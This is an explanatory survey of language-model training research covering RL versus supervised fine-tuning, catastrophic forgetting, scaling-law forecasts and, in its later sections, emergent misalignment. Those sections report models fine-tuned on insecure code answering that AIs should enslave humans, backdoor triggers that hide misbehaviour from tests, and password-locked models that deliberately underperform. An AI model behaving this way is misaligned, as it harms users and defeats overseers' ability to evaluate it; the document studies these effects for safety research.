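| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards every strategy that works, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reinforces only the strategies in its examples. SFT on examples of one strategy therefore eliminates others, even ones that would have solved the training problems. One theory uses this difference to explain why SFT usually causes more forgetting than RL.

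More generally, the team defines the overlap c between a new task and a training problem as the dot product of their feature vectors, divided by the squared length of the training problem's vector. After any amount of training, the probability of strategy z on the new task is proportional to

P₀(z) · [Pₜ(z | x) / P₀(z | x)]^c

where P₀ is the probability before training, Pₜ(z | x) is the current probability on training problem x, and the factors for all the training problems multiply together.

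In the example, suppose that training on one problem has reduced C from 10% to 1% on that problem. On a new task, C also falls to 1% if the task's overlap with that problem is 1, falls to about 3% if the overlap is 0.5, and stays at 10% if there is no overlap. If the overlap is −0.5, C rises to about 27%, so the same training would help a task that needs C.

### Coverage after 1,024 attempts

The theory may also explain Yue and colleagues' finding that RL can raise pass@1 while reducing coverage. Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems needing A, B and C. In the example above, average pass@1 is 33% both before and after RL, but pass@64 falls from almost 100% to 67% because the model no longer uses C. If more of the problems needed A, pass@1 would rise and pass@64 would still fall.

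Coverage can also rise without any new strategy. Suppose a base model has a 0.05% chance of using the only strategy that solves a problem. It then has about a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL removes enough other strategies to raise the strategy's probability to 5%, the model is almost certain to solve the problem in the same number of attempts.

Ziheng Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each problem to look for both effects. The table shows the percentages before and after RL on mathematics. The sampling settings differed slightly from those in the earlier tests. BoxNet is a planning task in which the model must move coloured boxes to their targets.

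| Test | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@1024 | Gemma, pass@1 | Gemma, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

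The AIME results are weak evidence because each test has only 30 problems. Qwen's fall on AIME 2024 comes from two problems. In 1,024 attempts at each, the base model solved one three times and the other once, while the RL model never solved either. Its rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems. By the researchers' own statistical test, changes this small could easily arise by chance.

The BoxNet results are better evidence of wider coverage. Qwen solved 17 more of the 100 problems, and Gemma solved 14 more, although Gemma answered correctly less often overall. It gave 2,819 fewer correct answers on the 16 problems it could already solve, and 1,011 correct answers on the 14 new ones.

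The clearest individual loss is on a CodeContests programming problem that requires summing the differences between all pairs in a long list. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, for instance by sorting the list first. After RL on mathematics and code, the model failed every time because its programs were too slow. Across all 377 problems, the trained model solved 12 that the base model had not and failed on 22 that the base model had solved. Its pass@1 still rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

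Changing the sampling settings may recover some lost coverage. In experiments by Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its RL version on AIME at 64 attempts. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent, improved the RL model's coverage when it had many attempts. The 32-billion-parameter RL model stayed ahead of its base model throughout. On logic-grid puzzles, which the team thought were rare in the pretraining data, RL widened both models' coverage.

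### How realistic the assumptions are

To check whether RL changes the choice of strategy, Ziheng Cheng and colleagues had another language model classify the methods in Qwen's answers to 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from both the base and RL versions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, a statistically significant drop that supports the idea that RL concentrates on fewer strategies. On one programming problem, the base model used three methods, while the RL model used the same one in all 16 answers.

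However, 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a method that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These methods may not be new, since a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it shows that RL could change coverage without creating strategies but can't show whether RL ever creates them.

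The theory also assumes that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on tasks outside the training domain. This is hard to accept given one BoxNet problem, which Gemma failed in all 1,024 attempts before RL and solved in 749 afterwards. Its original success rate was therefore probably below 0.3%. For a change of strategy alone to raise this to 73%, RL would have had to eliminate strategies that made up more than 99% of the model's original choices. A simpler explanation seems to be that the model also became better at carrying out plans.

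After RL, a model can also fail to stop after a correct action, which doesn't look like a change of strategy. In one tool-use test, the base model correctly issued a single request to look up facts about axolotls. After RL, the model issued the same request but then generated further, made-up conversation and repeated the request, so the grader marked the answer wrong.

The result in the worked example also depends on two conditions. In the long-run limit, only the strategies with the most support from the training problems survive, so A and B both survive only if their support is exactly equal, which is unlikely unless they work on the same problems. The theory also requires a tiny penalty for moving away from the base model. Without it, RL would eventually train the model to choose A every time. Huan and colleagues turned the penalty off in their RL run and still saw broad gains, but they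 stopped after 140 steps, long before that limit.

The researchers describe their results as compatible with the theory. To predict a result, they would need to know which strategies a new task requires and how much the task overlaps with the training problems, and nobody can reliably measure either in a large language model.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers, then taught it to add 2. The network quickly forgot the sums it had learned first. The second round of training did not penalise mistakes on the first set, as joint training would have, so updates that damaged the earlier sums went uncorrected.

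A low score after training doesn't always mean that the model has lost the knowledge. After supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, Gemma's score on a yes-or-no test of spotting false statements fell from 61.2% to zero. A model that had forgotten the relevant facts could still get about half of the questions right by guessing, so a score of zero suggests that Gemma had stopped giving answers the grader could read, perhaps because it had started reasoning at length in a mathematical style.

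In 2025 Junhao Zheng and colleagues argued that performance on an old task often drops because a model no longer applies its knowledge to that task correctly, and that a little further training can restore performance. They called this spurious forgetting. The right remedy depends on whether knowledge is lost or only misapplied, since a few examples can restore an answer format but not a large body of lost facts.

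### Distance from the base model

In September 2025 Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared RL and SFT runs that had reached similar performance on a new task, and found that the RL models had kept more of their earlier abilities. How much a model forgot depended on how far its outputs on the new task had moved from the base model's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The researchers named the result RL's Razor because, among the many ways to solve a new task, RL tends to find one close to the original model.

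The earlier example shows why. Suppose a task accepts either A or B, and measure the distance as

KL = Σ new(z) · ln[new(z) / base(z)]

summed over the strategies.

| New model's behaviour | Success on the new task | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| A 67% of the time, B 33% | 100% | 0.11 |
| Always A | 100% | 0.51 |
| Always B | 100% | 1.20 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from answers the model already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate examples, even ones the model would almost never have produced. If all the examples use an approach the model rarely takes, SFT changes the model much more than necessary.

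How much a model forgets seems to depend more on how close it stays to its original outputs than on the training method. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Shenfeld and colleagues accepted any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. They fine-tuned a network on correct labels chosen to keep it as close as possible to its original outputs, and this version of SFT forgot even less than RL. Howard Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the following month, attributing most of RL's advantage to its use of the model's own answers.

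Huan and colleagues had already found that RL changed models less than SFT did. On an instruction-following test, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 for their RL model and 0.283 for a version fine-tuned on short solutions. They also asked models to write a resignation email. RL had changed the ranking of 14 tokens, mostly ones relevant to the request. SFT on long solutions had changed 158, and the model filled its reply with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", left over from its mathematics training.

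A model can stay close to the base model and still lose an ability. In the table, the model closest to the base has lost strategy C completely, so it would fail any task that needs C. KL divergence on the new task measures how much the model's behaviour has changed overall, but not which other tasks depended on the behaviour it lost.

### The order of domains

Yang and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on one domain after another to see whether the order affected how much ability it lost in earlier ones. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Further training on mathematics lowered this to 25.4%, while further training on logic or puzzles lowered it by less than one percentage point. These scores come from a separate final evaluation and are not comparable with those logged during training.

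A model trained on mathematics and then science did much better in science than one trained in the reverse order, scoring 40.8% compared with 25.4%. It also did better in mathematics, the domain it had practised first, scoring 83.3% compared with 77.8%.

The differences were larger with three domains. The table includes the orders with the best and worst averages, so the effect of order looks larger than it would for two orders picked at random.

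| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each domain | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% | 56.3% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% | 71.9% |

The model scored only 63.8% on logic right after training on it, so its earlier training must have made logic harder to learn rather than causing the model to forget it. Training on science first lowered the final logic score by 7.6 points, and training on mathematics first lowered it by 0.3, but training on both first lowered it by 24.3. A developer who tests domains only in pairs could therefore miss a much larger effect in the full sequence.

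Mixing the domains gave the best average and the best scores in science and logic, though not in mathematics. NVIDIA likewise found that training on one environment at a time caused severe regressions. Yang and colleagues tested only one small model, so the best order may differ for other models.

### Remedies for forgetting

Mixed training requires all the data at once, which is impractical when a developer adds an ability to a finished model. The simplest substitute is replay, which mixes some old examples into the new training data so that training can correct damage as it happens. In 2022 Thomas Scialom and colleagues taught the instruction-tuned model T0 eight new tasks in sequence while replaying only about 1% of the data from earlier tasks, and the model kept almost all of its previous performance. But replay mainly protects the abilities that the old examples exercise, and a developer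 who starts from someone else's model may not have its training data.

Another remedy penalises changes to the weights. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, trains on the loss

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the new task would move two parameters from 0 to 1, with a loss of ½(θ − 1)² for each, and λ is 1. The best value for each parameter is then 1/(1 + F). One that is important to the old task, with F = 9, moves only to 0.1, while an unimportant one, with F = 0.1, moves to 0.91.

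The penalty needs no old data during the new training, but it relies on a rough estimate of each parameter's importance, made at a single setting of the weights. If the new task needs a large change to an important parameter, the penalty forces a compromise between the old and new tasks. RL developers often penalize changes to the model's outputs instead of its weights, usually with the KL divergence from the starting model.

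Small adapters limit how much training can change a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so a developer can keep one adapter for each task and switch between them.

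An adapter can still interfere with other abilities while it is attached. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Dan Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on code and mathematics. LoRA preserved more ability outside the training domain than full fine-tuning did, but in most settings it learned less within that domain.

Merging repairs some of the damage after training. The developer averages the weights of the old and new models:

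θ = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · θ_new.

An α of 0 gives the old model and an α of 1 gives the new one. Averaging their weights can work because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights tend to stay in the same low-error basin. In 2021, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged an image model with its fine-tuned version. The averaged model kept the accuracy gained on the target task and did better than the fine-tuned version on pictures of a different style, such as sketches.

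Developers can also merge several specialists trained from the same base model by adding all their weight changes to that base. This needs no further training, but if two specialists' training moved the same parameters in opposite directions, the changes partly cancel and the merged model can lose some of both skills.

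## How well the abilities of a broadly trained model can be predicted

Before a large training run, developers can use smaller runs to forecast how well the model will predict text overall, but forecasts of its score on any particular task are much less reliable.

### Forecasting the training loss

A model's pretraining loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in a body of text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11%. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this loss falls along smooth curves as models, datasets and compute grow. A common form of the curve is

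L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to small models.

The loss curve is smooth partly because the loss averages over many kinds of prediction. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model suddenly learns arithmetic. If its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, its overall loss falls by only 0.0004. A forecast of the overall loss can therefore be accurate without showing when the model will learn arithmetic.

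Even predicting the loss requires care. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted such curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. Trying only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size gave no usable curve, but trying 256 gave one that accurately predicted the loss of larger models. Small models are very sensitive to their settings, and small errors in a fitted curve grow as it is extended to larger models.

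### From loss to a task score

Predicting a task score requires a second step. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tests:

1. Train 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the same mixture of data.
2. Measure each model's loss on the correct answers to the test questions. Fit the formula above to this task loss and use it to predict the large model's task loss.
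3. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts task loss into accuracy.
4. Put the predicted task loss into that curve.

The small models used about 1% of the large models' compute. For both large models, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points on four of the eight tests, and the average error over all eight was about 4 points. Predicting accuracy directly from model size (N) and amount of training data (D), without first predicting the loss, gave an average error of more than 30 points.

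Both steps introduce errors. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the first step overestimated the task loss by 13% for one model and 16% for the other, so the predicted accuracy was too low. How much such an error matters depends on where the model sits on the curve in the second step. Take a four-option test with

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(L − 0.8))).

At a true loss of 0.8, accuracy is 62.5%, and overestimating the loss by 5% lowers the predicted accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. At a true loss of 1.2, where accuracy is still close to chance, the same error lowers the prediction by only 0.6 points. But if all the small models are on that flat part of the curve, it is hard to predict from them where the steep part begins.

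The errors in the two steps can also cancel out. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the first step was off by 11.4% and the second by 4.3%, but the combined forecast was off by 1.8%. An accurate combined forecast therefore does not prove that either step will work on the next model.

The format of the questions also affects whether small models can be used to predict a larger model's score. Bhagia and colleagues scored a model by which full answer it assigned the highest probability. If they had listed the options in the prompt and required a letter as the reply, the small models would have been no help, because models can't do that task until they have several billion parameters.

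### Why wrong answers make accuracy harder to forecast

A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong answer 15%, with the rest spread over other text. A larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The larger model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the small model does, but it chooses the wrong one.

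Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how closely different scores track compute in five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other options, this fell to about 40% of the questions. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

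### Why smooth progress can look sudden

If a task succeeds only when ten independent steps are all correct, the chance of success is the chance of getting any one step right, raised to the tenth power.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Raising the success rate on each step from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the task score by less than 3 percentage points. A smaller improvement, from 0.8 to 0.95, raises the task score by 49 points. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model at 0.5 would usually score zero, so its later progress would seem sudden.

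This arithmetic was central to a dispute that began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, and found that the loss on six such tasks improved while scores were still near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right.

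In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps in ability came from researchers' choice of metric. With the same model outputs, a metric that gives credit for each correct digit can show steady improvement where exact matching shows a leap. Tests with too few questions also make improvement look more sudden, because they can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero.

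In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested more than 30 models trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the pretraining loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematics word problems, models of every size scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct answer, a continuous metric, and found the same threshold. The Brier score, another continuous metric, improved before the threshold, but they note that this doesn't necessarily mean the models were getting better at the task. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their data and way of dividing text into tokens.

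A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues decided what counts as a jump. Suppose four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The Schaeffer measure divides the total rise, 85 points, by the median step, 10 points, to give 8.5. This is below the threshold for emergence, although the last step, a rise of 70 points, is plainly a jump.

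Chance in training can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that were trained to add numbers and differed only in their random starting conditions. When the models were tested on longer numbers, their scores formed distinct clusters instead of spreading around an average, even with a continuous metric. If 20% of runs at a given size learn a skill and the rest don't, the average score of 20% doesn't describe any of them. A developer who trains one large model needs to know the odds that it will learn the skill, which can't be estimated from a single small run.

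The metric explanation is probably right for many tasks, but it only partly restores predictability. Someone who needs a ten-step job done correctly cares about the strict score, and partial credit helps forecast that score only if researchers can identify the steps and measure each one. One model's failure on a test also doesn't prove that models with a similar design will fail. On a vocabulary test called Word in Context, GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, a model with a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

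### How often task scores follow a simple curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the results of an earlier project that had tested models on 46 tasks. Scores on only 18 of these (39%) closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as the models improved, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend.

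The trends also depended on seemingly minor details. On one reading test, models trained on a text collection called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than those trained on another, C4, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text. On a test of common sense, one project found a clean trend and another found scores that rose and fell. Their setups differed in details such as the number of answer options.

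The 39% comes from one project and one type of formula, so it is not a general rate of predictability. Bhagia and colleagues' S-shaped curve, for example, can fit some tasks that a straight line can't. Still, the result means developers have to check a trend for each task and each training setup before relying on it.

The relationship between a model's loss and its abilities seems more robust. According to Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper, models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities when pretrained on the same data, even if they differ in size or design. A developer who changes only the model can therefore learn a lot about its abilities from its loss, but one who adds a new domain to the data can't assume that equal loss still means equal ability.

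### Forecasts when small models score zero

Newer methods look for signs of progress before a model can complete the task. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make a test easier by giving the model part of a worked solution. They then fit one formula to scores at every model size and hint level:

accuracy = max(F, L + (U − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute, H is the hint level, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. F, L and U set the lowest and highest scores, and the β's are fitted constants. In this formula, hints and compute trade off at a fixed rate. If β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 4, a hint level of 0.5 has the same effect as adding two to C, which means using 100 times as much compute. A small model's score with that hint can then be used to predict the score of an unaided model trained with 100 times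 the compute.

On school word problems, van Adrichem and colleagues used small models and hints to forecast the score of a model with at least 1,000 times as much compute. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The researchers concentrated on cases where some models scored zero and others didn't, so the improvement would probably be smaller on easier tests. The method also needs correct solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints, and the most accurate forecast used both.

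Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also use written solutions. They run an expert's solution through the model and measure how well it predicts each token, giving more weight to informative tokens. The model doesn't have to produce an answer, and it may be able to predict the crucial step in a proof long before it can write the whole proof. On six difficult tests, rankings of 18 models based on a combination of these measurements had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true rankings, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on the loss on web text. During training, such measurements roughly halved the error in forecasts over an 18-fold increase in compute.

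*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 earlier training runs. After observing the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted the remaining scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 points. S-shaped curves had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true later loss. The network also used the loss on individual tokens, which contains information that averaging removes. Its forecasts require a run that has already begun, so a developer can't use them to decide whether to start one.

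### What a given amount of compute can reach

These methods mostly forecast models trained by a known recipe. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how good a model can become after fine-tuning and other later training, given its pretraining compute. It uses the scores of about 7,000 models to fit a capability boundary for each of six tests. The boundary is the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. With 10²⁴ arithmetic operations of pretraining, it was 83% for following instructions and 54% for the hardest problems in a mathematics collection.

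Boundaries fitted to older models were then checked against newer ones. On four tests covering science, professional knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models exceeded the old boundary more often, and the boundary kept rising.

Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the boundary for professional knowledge but far below it for mathematics and instruction following. Pretraining compute therefore predicts a model's knowledge better than it predicts skills that developers improve through later training. The estimates also leave out the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A new training method could raise the boundary without any change in pretraining, and the increase could not be predicted from older data.

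### Why scores on different tasks rise together

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which makes overall progress easier to forecast than progress on a single task. Researchers use factor analysis and related methods to look for a few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences between models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a figure of 79.4% for a set of frontier models.

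A shared factor can explain most of the variation in models' test scores and still give imprecise predictions. If it accounts for 79.4% of the variance on a test, the unexplained part has a standard deviation about 45% as large as the total (√(1 − 0.794)). On a test where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a forecast based on general ability alone would typically be off by about 7 points. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge, although its sample was small.

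The shared factor also doesn't show that training on one task helped with another. Developers usually add data, compute and practice in many domains at once, so scores could rise together without any transfer between domains. In that case, a model trained heavily in one domain could improve there without improving in the others.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, reports that this score predicts results on individual benchmarks well overall, although one model may be better at coding and another at interpreting images. It cites an analysis that found a second factor, a pattern of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common among Anthropic's Claude models.

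In 2026 Epoch's Capabilities Index stayed near its earlier trend, while cyber ability, as measured by the UK AI Security Institute, rose faster than its own earlier trend. These results are compatible because an average can obscure faster progress in one domain. Suppose an index averages ten domains that each rise by 10 points a year, and one of them starts rising by 20. The index then rises by 11 points a year instead of 10, a difference that is easy to mistake for noise. Anyone concerned about a particular domain therefore has to measure it directly.

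### Tasks that nobody has tested

As a model's range grows, the number of possible tasks grows faster than people's ability to test them. If a model had 100 atomic skills and could apply them in any order, there would be 9,900 ordered pairs of different skills and 970,200 ordered triples. Testing each skill separately would miss failures in passing results from one skill to the next. The experiments with chained functions suggest that a little practice at that step can make many untested combinations work at once. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers probably don't know the full range of tasks that language models can perform from a prompt, because nobody lists those tasks in pretraining.

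A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model can't do a task. If a model fails all 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3% (a model with that rate would fail all 100 about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a 3% success rate, a million attempts by users would produce about 30,000 successes.

Test scores also depend on the prompt. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, gave models up to 511 worked examples and found that adding examples helped by different amounts in arithmetic, common sense and translation. They also fitted a formula to versions of two Llama 2 models and used it to make 15 predictions about five other models. Thirteen were within 7 points, but one, for a small Gemma model on common sense, was off by 26.

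Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that testing with prompts missed. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. After fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations, the models often performed well without the password. The researchers had hidden the ability themselves, so they knew the demonstrations had not taught it.

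With an ordinary model, the distinction is harder to make. Wei and colleagues describe models with only 40 million parameters that benefited from being fine-tuned to write out the steps of eight-digit addition, whereas GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters to do three-digit addition from a prompt. The fine-tuning may have taught the small models a method they lacked. Whether it did matters little to someone estimating what others could do with a released model, if the fine-tuning takes little compute. A careful test would therefore include some fine-tuning on each ability of concern, but each ability needs its own training run, and the evaluator must already have thought of it.

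## How bad behaviour spreads from one task to others

Transfer can carry faults as well as skills from one task to another. A language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, may start giving harmful answers on subjects the examples didn't cover. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at other tasks, because a model with this fault can still answer fluently, but its advice might hurt someone.

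### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the best-known case in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that did not mention security, each paired with an answer consisting only of code with a vulnerability. As expected, the fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

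The researchers also asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm, and a similar check removed incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some of these answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AIs should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The researchers had selected the questions, so these percentages don't estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

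Control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough. Models trained on the same insecure code did not either when the user in the training examples had openly asked for it, for example for teaching. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests.

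Betley and colleagues concluded that the important factor is the intent the examples imply. A programmer who supplies flawed code for a security class is being helpful, but hiding the same code in a customer's software is evidence of malice.

### How far the effect extends

Bad behaviour can also spread from training data that contains no code. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences. They then deleted the instructions from the data and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers, many of which had unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training data. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also misbehaved more when they had to answer in the form of a Python program. In another experiment, the model misbehaved only when the user's message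 contained a trigger, such as a particular word, so a test without the trigger would have missed the misbehaviour.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced stronger emergent misalignment in small models by training them on three new datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. The models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% in earlier work. Even a model with half a billion parameters became misaligned, although larger models usually gave misaligned answers more often.

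*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that this spread of bad behaviour is real but brittle. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but the researchers found that much of this recovery came from a difference in the length of the answers in their datasets. Once they had evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. An experiment that appears to test whether misalignment is permanent may therefore be measuring the effect of a superficial feature such as answer length.

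### A harmful persona

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of authors, and a model learns to imitate all of them. According to one explanation, a model trained on insecure code can fit that code by imitating a malicious character, and it then keeps imitating that character on other subjects.

Some evidence of how bad behaviour spreads comes from activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI separated a model's activations into features and found one associated with a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other teams found a direction in the activations that they could add to make a model more misaligned or remove to make it less so.

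Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that harmful behaviour spreads mainly to inputs that resemble the training data. They took 822 user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training examples. They then fine-tuned the models and scored their answers for harm. Prompts closer to the training examples tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

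The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the noise, and reported the best layer for each model, though many other layers showed the same pattern. They also rewrote datasets in another format, turning medical advice into code or insecure code into advice. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%, although the content had not changed.

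To test the persona explanation, Li and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models told to be evil. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.75 in the fine-tuned models but only −0.08 in the models told to be evil. They concluded that fine-tuning does not simply give the model a general evil persona.

The correlation varied widely around this average across the four models, though. With evil instructions, it was +0.69 in Google's Gemma but −0.66 in Olmo, an open model. Fine-tuning Olmo gave a similar correlation of −0.65. The experiment is good evidence against a persona that is equally strong on every subject, but it doesn't rule out one that appears more readily in contexts resembling the training data.

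Li and colleagues also found evidence that misaligned models do not all share one internal direction. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%. A safety measure built from one misaligned model could therefore make another worse.

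### Erosion of earlier safety training

Giordani (2025) offers another explanation in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. He argues that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away a model's safety training, so that behaviour from pretraining returns, rather than teaching it anything new. He compared three versions of a Qwen coding model: the base model, the version tuned to follow instructions, and that version after further training on insecure code. One test measured the probability each model gave to an answer in which an assistant wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The probability was similar for the base and insecure-code models, and much lower for the instruction-tuned model.

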